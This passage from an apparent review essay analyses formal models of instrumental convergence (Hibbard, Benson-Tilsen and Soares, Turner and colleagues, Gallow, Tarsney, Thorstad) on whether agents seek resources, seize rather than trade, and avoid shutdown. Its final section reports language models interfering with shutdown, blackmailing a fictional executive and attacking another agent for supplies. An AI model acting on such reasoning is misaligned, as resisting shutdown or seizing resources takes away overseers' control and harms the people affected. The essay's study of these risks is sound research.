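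Hibbard's case for learned values relies on the success of programs like the Atari player. He doesn't expect the agent's model ever to become exactly right, because a true model of the universe would have more states than the agent could observe in a trillion years. He sees no realistic answer to tampering except to devote significant resources to defending the agent. This is slightly awkward because the design has no built-in self-protection, so the designers will have to provide the defence until the agent has learned how tampering harms its performance.

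Hibbard also removes from the agent's options any action that directly rewrites its program. The agent could still build another machine to perform what he calls brain surgery on the agent itself. No simple filter can catch every such plan, so the design has to give the agent no motive to make such plans.

Hibbard does claim to have removed one motive for the agent to tamper with the definition of its utility function. The tea-serving assistant in an earlier section deleted the rule that would have changed its goal to coffee, because the rule worked against its present goal. The self-modeling agent's past values come from a utility function that its program updates as people change. Its model learns to predict the results of that whole procedure, so the agent expects the updates to continue and has no reason to see them as a loss. Hibbard claims only that this makes tampering less likely.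 That seems right, since the design addresses one known reason for tampering and cannot exclude others. It also depends on the learned model being accurate about a kind of change that the agent may never have tried.

Hibbard admits that the complete design, with its eight interacting parts, is complex and likely to contain errors, and he thinks a proof that it is ethical is very unlikely. He would rather estimate the probability of failure and try to reduce it. That is a reasonable aim for upgrades and minor injuries, which produce plenty of data, but it will be much harder for rare disasters, which give the agent and its designers few examples to learn from.

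### Later responses

Few other researchers seem to have discussed the framework. The mathematician Benja Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in a January 2015 weekly report that Hibbard (2015) quotes in his reply. Fallenstein saw it as a limited version of AIXI that could handle some kinds of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the results of calculations it has not carried out. For example, if an agent's average score has risen every time it upgraded its hardware, a simple model could predict another rise, even if the model was far too small to simulate a world that contained the agent.

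Hibbard's approach partly answers an objection in *World-models containing self-models*. An agent that checks many candidate programs, like AIXItl, does too much computation for any one of them to simulate it step by step. A program that predicts only the agent's average score doesn't need to simulate the agent, but it can't predict behaviour that past averages don't indicate.

In his reply, Hibbard stresses two other benefits: the agent can learn when to act at random, and its utility function stays consistent with its definition. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, reports that his 2012 paper on human values won a prize for AI safety research but "has since been largely forgotten". He regards Stuart Russell's later book *Human Compatible* as a form of vindication, because Russell also wants machines to learn human preferences from people and act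 on them. The two agree on what the agent should value, but their agreement does not extend to how it should estimate the worth of an upgrade.

The most similar later agent is Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). At each step, it estimates the reward it will get if it goes on behaving as it predicts it will, then picks the best next action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably plan this way too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

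Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's as it learns. The proof relies on an unproved conjecture about how the agent's shortfall behaves after actions it would not normally take. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five test environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

These results give some support to Hibbard's idea that an agent can act well by choosing one step at a time on learned values, but they do not cover buying memory. Meulemans and colleagues point out that Self-AIXI learns about its policy and its environment separately, so its beliefs about the two cannot depend on each other. An agent deciding whether to buy 8 units of memory needs beliefs that do, because it has to predict that a change in its environment, such as a new component in its computer, will change how well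 it chooses.

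## Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent in a universe of resources

Unlike Hibbard's agent, which has to learn from experience what more memory would do for it, the agent in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* knows from the start what every resource would let it do. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote the paper with contributions from Nate Soares, according to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015). The core idea came from Benja Fallenstein.

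Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to support Omohundro's informal argument with proofs. They compare the task to forecasting a game against a much stronger chess program. You can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its next move. Similarly, they try to show that an agent will gather resources, but not how it will do so.

### Regions and resources

Their universe consists of a finite number of regions. At each time step the agent takes an action in every region, and a region's next state depends only on that action and its present state. The agent has a pool of resources, which it can divide among the regions. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. The region then returns some resources, which may be more or fewer than the agent put in. Any resources the agent doesn't send stay in the pool. The agent can always halt, which requires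 no resources.

A resource can be anything that makes an action possible, such as fuel, a technology for turning ore into steel, or a spacecraft the agent needs to do anything in a distant region.

The agent's utility depends on how things stand at the end:

total utility = U₁(final state of region 1) + … + Uₙ(final state of region n)

The agent picks the sequence of actions and allocations with the highest total utility. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes this total as a sum over every step, but in the original paper only the final state counts. This makes gathering resources more attractive, because the agent gives up no utility during the steps it spends gathering them.

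### Cheap lunches

The theorems use three definitions. A null action gives the agent nothing beyond what it put in. An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that returns everything the agent puts in and, at some point, something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which eventually return the energy it took to build them. The formal definition is stricter than this example, since it requires the agent to get everything back at every step.

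An axe fits the definition better. Suppose an agent has an axe and three logs. In one region, a workshop, it can turn each log into a chair, and each chair there at the end is worth 1. It doesn't care what happens in the other region, a wood. If it sends the axe to the wood, it gets back the axe and five more logs, so it can make eight chairs instead of three.

The lemma concerns an agent that can add a cheap lunch to its plan using only resources the plan leaves idle. The lunch returns those resources at every step, so the agent never has less than under the original plan and can still do everything else in it. If the agent is indifferent to the region where it takes the lunch, its utility stays the same. So if the original plan was one of the best available, the plan with the lunch is too.

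This shows only that nothing stops the agent from felling the wood. If the workshop had room for just three chairs, felling the wood and leaving it would be equally good. The main theorem gives a condition under which the agent must take something:

1. Find the best result the agent can get elsewhere without taking anything from the region. In the example this is 3.
2. Suppose a cheap lunch in the region would supply what the agent needs for a better result elsewhere, such as 8.
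3. The agent is indifferent to the region, so whatever happens there adds the same amount to the total in both cases.
4. Every plan that takes nothing from the region is therefore worse than the plan with the lunch, and every best plan takes something.

Another theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, but values it less than what it could gain by using the region's resources elsewhere. If the standing wood is worth 4 to the agent, felling it gives 8 and leaving it gives 3 + 4 = 7, so the agent fells it. If the wood is worth 6, leaving it gives 3 + 6 = 9, so the agent leaves it standing.

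Neither theorem determines how much the agent takes. Both would hold even if it took only one log. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad stresses this gap for arguments about power in general. An agent might pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity, and showing that it would pursue that much requires a much stronger argument.

### The Bit Universe

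Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example shows an agent taking nearly everything. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Each region has a weight, and the agent's utility is the total number of 1s at the end, with each 1 multiplied by its region's weight.

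If one region has a weight of zero, and the others have positive weights and contain at least m zeros at the start, then every best plan burns all the bits in the weightless region, or all but one. Suppose a plan leaves two bits there unburned. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could do better by burning one of those bits and using the energy to turn the 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit in a region it values, because turning m zeros into 1s takes m units of energy and the weightless region has supplied at most m − 2. It would have done better to burn the leftover bits instead.

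Suppose people live in a region that reads 0101, and the only other region reads 0000 and has a weight of 1.

| Weight of the people's region | Total if the agent leaves it alone | Best total | The people's region at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | XXXX |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 | XXXX |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 1111 |

The agent always changes the region. When the weight is low, it burns the region for energy. When the weight is high, it brings in energy from outside and fills the region with 1s. If the people there liked 0101, they lose that pattern in both cases.

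Thorstad objects that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could give the people's region a high weight so that the agent would send resources there. The bottom row shows why that may not be enough, since the agent also has to value the right arrangement. But Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that designers would get this wrong. Benson-Tilsen and Soares instead rely on a separate claim that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

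Thorstad also suggests a simple technical fix, multiplying the utility of each act by γ, the probability that people would not judge it morally catastrophic, or by γ². Suppose γ is 0.5 for felling the wood and 1 for leaving it. Multiplying by γ reduces the utility of felling from 8 to 4, which is still more than the 3 for leaving the wood. Multiplying by γ² reduces it to 2, so the agent leaves the wood standing. A large enough gain would outweigh either penalty. Thorstad's other version, in which the agent ignores any act whose γ falls below a threshold, avoids that problem but still depends on the agent estimating γ well.

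### What the agent represents about itself

The agent in this model is Cartesian. It occupies no region, nothing can damage it, and it always finishes its calculations. It still gathers resources, because it predicts that its later actions will depend on what is in its pool. It needs no other model of itself, such as a representation of a body.

The agent would choose differently if its predictions left out this dependence. If it wrongly believed it could make eight chairs without any logs, it would have no reason to fell the wood and would end up with three chairs. So Hibbard's condition about resource limits holds here, even though the agent has no vulnerability to account for. Ring and Orseau's survival agent is the opposite case, since it protects its program but has no reason to acquire computing power.

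However, Hibbard was mainly concerned with computing resources, and this agent doesn't need more computing power to choose its actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they treat the agent as "more or less omniscient". They expect that modeling an agent with limited reasoning might reveal further instrumental goals, such as acquiring computing power, learning facts that are hard to compute, and becoming more rational.

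They also write that the agent has "special status in the laws of physics", which makes self-preservation awkward to study. To model death, they suggest that once certain regions enter certain states, the agent could permanently lose every action that has an effect. To model limited computing power, they suggest that the agent could act only once every hundred turns until it acquired a particular resource. They consider both workarounds ad hoc and would prefer to make the agent part of its environment, perhaps by building on Orseau and Ring's space-time framework.

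Even so, they conclude that powerful AI systems will probably have incentives to preserve themselves and to amass resources. Their theorems support only the claim about resources. Either workaround would extend the argument to self-preservation, but only because someone had written the agent's dependence on its hardware into its prediction rules.

### Can extra resources hurt?

The proofs depend on the claim that resources "are never detrimental". This is true by construction in the model, because the agent can leave anything it doesn't need in the pool, where it needs no upkeep, never decays and affects nobody. Tarsney accepts that resources such as money, energy and computing power make an agent more powerful, but warns that treating them as useful for any goal "involves quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices open some possibilities and close off others.

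Storage is the simplest drawback to add. Suppose the agent has three chairs and a workshop with room for five, the wood yields its five logs only as a single lot, and each log left over at the end rots and spoils one chair. If the agent fells the wood, it can use two logs to make two more chairs, but the other three logs spoil three chairs and leave it with two, fewer than it started with. If it can dispose of the spare logs freely, it ends with five chairs, and felling is worthwhile again. The model therefore needs free disposal as well as free storage.

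Other agents are a more serious problem. In the model, a region's next state depends on what the agent does there, not on what it holds in its pool, so a neighbour cannot be alarmed by a growing stockpile. Suppose a real neighbour might burn down the workshop and the chairs in it if the agent felled the wood. Felling would then be worthwhile only if the chance of this was below 62.5 per cent. Tarsney makes a similar point about a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power carries great risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. He thinks the general usefulness of power might be a poor guide to what agents would do there.

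The agent also has to decide what to do with its items. It starts with four, and it can send each one to the workshop, send it to the wood or keep it, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible allocations. With nine items there are 19,683. The model's agent compares them all without using any resources, but a real one might overlook the best. Buying more computers would help less than one might expect. *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out that doubling the number of computers never quite halves the time a computation takes, because dividing up the work also takes time.

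These drawbacks limit how much an agent should gather and how fast, but the agent still has a reason to gather. In all three cases, the first few logs are worth having if the agent can take them separately and without alarming anyone.

### Trade or seizure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use the model to answer writers who thought powerful AI systems would treat people well or ignore them. Mark Waser had argued that ethics is an attractor, a pattern that intelligent behaviour tends to settle into, because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any purpose. J. Storrs Hall expected AI systems to behave ethically in order to gain from trade. Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

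In the model, buying logs and felling trees both count as taking resources from a region, and the agent does whichever brings in more. Suppose it can gain four logs, after payment, by trading with the wood's owner, or seize five logs and lose some of them overcoming the owner's resistance. It trades if it would lose two logs to resistance, but seizes the logs if it would lose only half a log. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that Waser is right only while trade is the easiest way to get resources from people, which they consider a reasonable assumption only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

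Hall's argument draws on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives an example. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If Freedonia makes 15 buns and swaps them for 8 of Sylvania's hotdogs, it saves 0.8 hours and Sylvania saves 2. But the law compares trading with not trading, and doesn't cover the case where Freedonia takes over Sylvania's kitchens.

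The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this objection with an AI that produces cat videos. If you can make a hundred videos a day and the AI could make vastly more with your resources, it might try to take those resources even if its chance of success were one in fifty thousand. Comparative advantage gives it a reason to trade with you only if something else already protects you. The post notes that this calculation assumes the AI would lose very little if the attempt failed.

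Reputation may be a stronger reason to trade than comparative advantage. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that others may be more willing to trade with an agent whose goals commit it to honouring contracts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model excludes this effect because nobody in any region can respond to the agent's utility function.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that better resources elsewhere don't protect the resources on Earth, because the agent will take both unless stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. They estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and that the living matter on it holds roughly 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. The living matter holds only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, so in the long run the agent would mainly want the land. Tipler could still be right for a while if all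 the agent's machines were busy at richer sites. In the model, any such delay is temporary, because the agent can always extend its plan and its idle resources never wear out.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) raises a different objection. He asks why an intelligent system would want to disable its safeguards, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". The model offers quite a good answer, because its agent has no wish to dominate anyone and strips a region only to use the resources elsewhere. Pinker also argues that engineers will build in safeguards as they go, as they did with table saws and cars. The model doesn't address this argument, because it takes the agent's utility function and available actions as given. But Pinker also assumed that AI progress would be slow enough to leave plenty of time for corrections, and it has been much faster than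 he expected.

### Where does the agent end?

Mark Neyer, who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, made the most direct criticism of the agent's lack of a body. His *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022) identifies three simplifications: the agent knows everything, it owns resources without being made of them, and nothing decays. He thinks each is harmless alone but that together they change the conclusion. A real AI system would depend on processors, cables, cooling pumps and a power station, all of which wear out, and it would understand these dependencies imperfectly. It would have to work out which things it could safely consume and which kept it running.

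A system that draws this boundary too widely passes up some resources, while one that draws it too narrowly may destroy something it needs, such as the workers who run the power station. Neyer concludes that the system's safest course may be to support all the complex agents around it, which would make Waser right.

The argument is strongest when the agent would risk a lot for a small gain. Suppose an agent expects a total utility of 100 and could add 1 by stripping another region, but might be unable to run without that region and so end up with zero utility. It should strip the region only if the chance of that outcome is below about 1 per cent. An agent that represents its own dependence on the world may therefore take less from it than the disembodied agent would.

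Several readers replied that such caution would not last. Donald Hobson expects the system to leave existing power stations alone only until it has built better ones. He also finds it inconsistent that the system would trust people, whose goals differ from its own, but regard an exact copy of itself as too dangerous. Richard Ngo accepts the argument against suddenly killing people but not against gradually automating them away, and adds that many rulers have met their need for cheap labour through slavery. Neyer partly concedes this, describing an AI that would keep people going until it managed to replace them. He doubts that replacement would be cheap, since in his experience even getting a robot to reseat an optical cable reliably is very hard.

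Another reader, Aaro Salosensaari, describes what could happen without an adequate self-model. A system that knew how to copy itself between data centres, but not that people build and maintain them, might fill every one it could reach. It would then have no free computing power left and might have damaged people's ability to produce more.

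## Randomly chosen goals in a world with an off state

Whether Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent strips a region depends on the weights in its utility function, which the modeller chooses. Omohundro and Bostrom claimed more broadly that the same instrumental actions serve a wide range of goals. Proving this requires reasoning about many goals at once. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) fix the world and vary the goal, then compare two moves by asking which is best for more of the goals an agent could have.

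### A measure of power

The world has a finite number of states, such as the rooms a robot could be in, and a set of moves. The agent always knows which state it is in. A goal assigns each state a reward, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. Modellers often represent a switched-off agent by a terminal state, where every move leads back to the same state.

The off state here can have any reward, whereas AIXI's death was always worth 0 to it. The agent keeps receiving the off state's reward for as long as it stays off, so for some goals being off is the best state.

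Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away. They measure the power of a state s as follows:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over the goals considered, of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can get from s onwards, for a given goal. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

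Suppose we draw each state's reward independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The off state then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. If it can choose among n states to stay in, its power is n/(n + 1).

An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with more power than the alternatives do. This includes much innocent behaviour, such as a student putting off choosing a main subject. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's informal argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. This model provides one, in which an action promotes a goal if it raises the total reward the agent can get.

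### Swapping rewards

Suppose a patient robot is at a fork. The left path leads to a final state X, and the right path leads to a junction where the robot can choose between two other final states, Y and Z. Going left is best only if X has the highest reward. Swapping the rewards of X and Y pairs each goal of this kind with one for which going right is best. Going right is also best for the goals that give Z the highest reward, so it is best for more goals overall. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to arrange them. Going left is best in the two that put the 3 on X, and going right is best in the other four.

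The general theorem uses the same swap whenever the options after one move contain a relabelled copy of the options after another. It shows that the move with more options is best for "most" goals. "Most" here means only that if we rearrange the rewards of any goal in every possible way, at least as many arrangements will favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. The theorem doesn't establish how large the majority is.

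For an agent that discounts the future, the copy has to match step by step, which is demanding. The condition is much easier to meet for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, because only the places where the agent could end up have to match. Turner and colleagues apply this easier condition to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in a "game over" state, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best for most ways of assigning rewards to the game, though few of them resemble its real scoring.

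The best policy does not necessarily seek power, as Turner and colleagues show with an example. In one small world, going north keeps three final states within reach, while going north-east keeps only two. North gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but north-east is the better move for two-thirds of random goals because going north is a detour for those goals.

### Five final states

A hypothetical robot can either switch itself off for good or walk through a corridor into one of four rooms, where it stays. We again draw all rewards independently and evenly between 0 and 1. If the robot is fully patient, the single step in the corridor doesn't affect its choice, so it compares only the five final states. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so being off is best for one goal in five. The range from 0 to 1 doesn't affect this result, because 24 of the 120 ways to assign five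 different rewards to the five states give the highest reward to the off state.

An impatient robot also cares about the corridor. With a discount factor of γ, pressing the switch is best if

reward for off > (1 − γ) × reward for the corridor + γ × reward for the best room

The corridor's reward averages 0.5 and the best of four rooms averages 0.8, so off is best for a fraction 0.5 − 0.3γ of goals. A robot that counts only the next step compares two random numbers, the rewards for off and the corridor, so it presses the switch for half of all goals. If the robot had to walk through ten corridors to reach the rooms, the fraction for which off is best would rise to 0.5 − 0.3γ¹⁰.

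The result also changes if several states replace the single off state. Thorstad imagines "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The patient robot enters Dreamland for half of all goals if it has four states, as many as there are rooms, and for 80 per cent if it has sixteen.

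Finally, we may not want to draw goals evenly. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of rewards are more likely in practice than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If the designers add 0.5 to the reward that each goal gives to off, off is best for 69 per cent of goals. But a robot that learns during training to value finishing its work may come to value off less than other states. If its reward for off is 0.5 lower, off is best for less than 1 per cent of goals.

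| Version of the example | Goals for which off is best |
|---|---|
| Fully patient robot, four rooms, one off state | 20% |
| γ = 0.9 | 23% |
| γ = 0.5 | 35% |
| γ = 0.9, with ten corridors before the rooms | 40% |
| Robot counts only the next step | 50% |
| Patient robot, off leads to four final states | 50% |
| Patient robot, off leads to sixteen final states | 80% |
| Patient robot, 0.5 added to the reward for off | 69% |
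| Patient robot, 0.5 taken from the reward for off | 0.6% |

Thorstad uses Dreamland to pose a dilemma. If agents really would go to Dreamland, designers have a simple remedy, which is to teach them about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the dream states are much alike and value them alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown depends on counting states.

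The second half of the dilemma is more serious. If all sixteen dream states share a single random reward, the share of goals for which the robot prefers Dreamland falls from 80 per cent back to 20. If the four rooms also share one reward, off is best for half of all goals. So the answer depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world and on whether the agent cares about the differences. There is some reason to expect more differences among the outcomes of staying on, because an agent that is still running can usually bring about more kinds of change than one that is switched off. But this is a claim about the real world and what agents value in it, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

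### The robot's map

The modeller puts the off state into the model and gives the agent a correct map, in which pressing the switch leads to a state the agent cannot leave. The theorem is about the best policies given that map, so it assumes that the agent represents its own vulnerability, as Hibbard's condition requires.

To see why the assumption matters, suppose the robot's map wrongly shows that the switch turns off only the corridor lights. The robot then expects to reach the same four rooms whether or not it presses the switch, with only the corridor lighting changed. It therefore presses the switch for half of all goals instead of a fifth. For many of those goals, it would not have pressed the switch if it had known that doing so would turn it off.

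Turner and colleagues consider incomplete maps, though not maps that leave out the agent's own shutdown. In their example, a left-hand junction leads to two final states and a right-hand junction to three, which gives the right more power. But two of the three are almost impossible to find, because the number of possible actions has ten billion digits and only one action leads to each state. An agent that learns by trial and error will discover both states on the left and only one on the right, so in practice the left gives it more power. Learning the map also increases the agent's power. With rewards between 0 and 1, its usable power at the starting state is 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it knows how to reach three final states and 0.83 once it knows how to reach all five.

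The model has no counterpart to Hibbard's other condition, which concerns resource limits. It defines the best policy without regard to how much computation finding it would take, and no state makes the agent better at choosing. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorem about resources comes from the regions model.

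### From best policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues caution that trained agents rarely find the best policy, and that in most real tasks an agent can observe only part of the world. Two of the follow-up papers that Thorstad lists bring the theory closer to these conditions.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, extend the argument from the best policy to any decision procedure that someone can easily redirect from one target to another. The reward-swapping argument applies to such a procedure even if it often makes mistakes. The argument requires that changing the target changes the choice, so that someone can direct the procedure toward each of the many outcomes as easily as toward the few.

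In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) assume that a trained agent has learned some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Those rewards don't determine how much the agent values situations it never encountered. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that when such an agent faces a new choice between shutting down and carrying on, it is likely to carry on.

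This result partly answers the objection that real goals are not chosen at random, because it counts only the goals that training has not ruled out. However, it still depends on an assumption about how training selects among those goals. Both papers prove theorems about models of trained agents and do not measure how often real agents resist shutdown.

### What random desires make more likely

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but from a larger set. His agent, Sia, can care about the whole course of events, including her own choices. If Sia wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may dislike stopping to turn humanity into computers, even if the computers would let her calculate more digits later.

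Gallow finds that if Sia makes a single choice between two acts, her random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. Suppose one act has a guaranteed outcome, while each of two others could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability. Averaging over four outcomes makes extreme values less likely, so the act with the guaranteed outcome is more likely than either of the others to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If her desires are normally distributed, it is best about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent.

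This bias has no obvious connection with gathering resources or self-improvement. If anything, Gallow thinks it may count against self-improvement, because Sia can't easily predict what she will choose once she is more intelligent. He also proves that in a choice between n acts, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being the one she prefers, which is 25 per cent when there are three acts.

When Sia makes a series of choices, two more biases appear. She tends to keep her present desires, although *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes whether rationality requires this. She also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues. In Gallow's example, a game offers a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one. She will very probably wait on the first day, since the first prize is unlikely to be the one she wants most.

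But an agent that favors having more choices may risk its life to get them. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so Sia will probably play. This is because her desires are random and so no more opposed to death than to anything else. An agent whose goals nearly all required it to be alive would take the safe option.

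A reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that his models contain no actions, such as developing technology, that make later actions more effective. Gallow replied that any two complete plans are still equally likely to be preferred. Because more plans begin by seeking power, an agent is more likely to start that way, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which reduces the likelihood. He said he had no idea which effect would be larger in the reader's example.

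The reader answered, correctly, that comparing plans in pairs doesn't tell us which first move is best. In the five-state robot example, off and any particular room are equally likely to have the higher reward, yet leaving the switch alone is the best first move for four goals in five. Gallow's own prize game has the same structure, so the disagreement is about how often real decisions share that structure.

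Gallow also notes that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Even if an agent with random desires were more likely to exterminate humanity than to garden, extermination could still be very unlikely. He concludes that these biases at most weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

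### Power that cannot rank every option

Tarsney defends more of the original claim, with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and its world. He describes each position an agent could be in by the lotteries it offers, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the position with more power than to refuse it. If that position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it.

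Survival roughly fits this pattern. A dead agent has only one lottery, the one that results from doing nothing, and a living agent could usually have that lottery too by doing nothing. So survival should be at least as good as death for nearly any goal. Our robot preferred off for one goal in five because the model treats off as a separate outcome, which the robot cannot get by doing nothing. In Tarsney's version, the robot would prefer off only if it cared about being off in itself, or about some effect of staying on, such as the electricity it uses.

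Gallow had anticipated a definition of this kind and thought it uninteresting, because an ability with no downside is trivially useful, as free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also concern what an agent will give up for power. If the more powerful position is better in every direction, any agent with preferences will accept at least some small risk to reach it. This answers the charge of triviality well, but how large a risk the agent will accept still depends on its goals.

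Tarsney's results don't cover pairs of options where each offers something the other lacks. He proves that no measure of power can rank all such pairs and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other four equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/7, with 1/7 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one gets a utility of 1 from the first option and 6/7 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/4 from the first and 3/7 from the second. To predict which option an unknown agent will take, we have to know which kind of agent is more common.

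Tarsney expects the theory to predict much more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. An agent with almost any goal would then do better by seeking that power, unless the attempt would seriously set back its goal or it could already expect to do well without it. He also says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people. That partly answers Gallow's distinction between "more likely" and "likely", because a disaster doesn't have to be probable to be worth preventing. But people would need to know how likely an agent is to seek power when the attempt might fail and failure would seriously set back its goal, and neither theory gives that probability.

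One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would all give way to anyone who asked for a different topping, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when they want different things and won't give way.

### From seeking power to disempowering humanity

Defenders of the informal argument often use everyday comparisons. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that drivers head to many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. The comparison fits Hibbard's condition well, since a driver stops because she knows her car can run out, but it doesn't show how far she would go to get the fuel.

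Thorstad distinguishes seeking some power from seeking enough to disempower humanity, and thinks neither the informal case nor the theorems show that a wide range of agents would seek that much.

The informal case begins with misaligned goals, meaning goals that people would not want an AI system to have. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely. One system learned to flip a red toy brick over instead of stacking it on a blue one, because its designers had based its reward on the height of the brick's underside or top face. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. But an agent that slightly overvalues green tea is also misaligned, and it threatens nobody. A misaligned agent would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared so much about something else that it outweighed disempowerment.

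Thorstad doubts that errors in simple systems will grow to this size in systems that understand what people want. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could identify what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what a trained agent would do with a real task and the means to carry it out. An agent can identify what people want without acting on it.

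He also objects that Turner and colleagues don't prove what the argument needs. Avoiding shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues also define power as only the ability to achieve one's goals, which could include saving whales. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country can seek power without wanting to obliterate its rivals, since it may give some weight to their people's welfare.

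Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about a particular agent by rearranging its goals. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped is possible, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person, and listing more crimes he might have committed doesn't make him likelier to commit one. Similarly, if training reliably taught an agent to accept shutdown, its acceptance need not be a matter of luck.

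Turner and colleagues could answer that they are describing what to expect when we know nothing about an agent's goals, and they agree that designers do know something. Thorstad is right that training is therefore decisive, but his example assumes an upbringing that worked. In the five-state world, raising the reward for off moved the share of goals favouring shutdown to 69 per cent, while lowering it by the same amount moved the share to less than 1 per cent. Only evidence about trained agents can show which way their training has moved them.

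## Language models faced with shutdown or short of resources

Since 2025, several groups have tested language models by threatening to switch them off or replace them, or by letting them run low on energy. Some models interfered with the shutdown, blackmailed a fictional executive or attacked another agent for its supplies. This behavior looks like what Omohundro predicted, but at least four causes could produce it.

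The model may have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off, as Omohundro's chess robot does. It may have learned in training to get past anything that stops it finishing, such as a missing file or a shutdown. It may be imitating stories in which an AI fights to survive. Or its instructions may have been unclear, and it misjudged what its users wanted. Only the first explanation requires the model to predict how being switched off would affect its later work.

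### What the models know about themselves

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) distinguishes five levels of self-knowledge:

1. The model can identify itself as an AI or a language model.
2. It can tell one setting from another, such as a test from real use.
3. It understands how its developers trained it.
4. It reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future, including whether someone will modify it or stop using it.
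5. It predicts its own behaviour and the limits of its reasoning.

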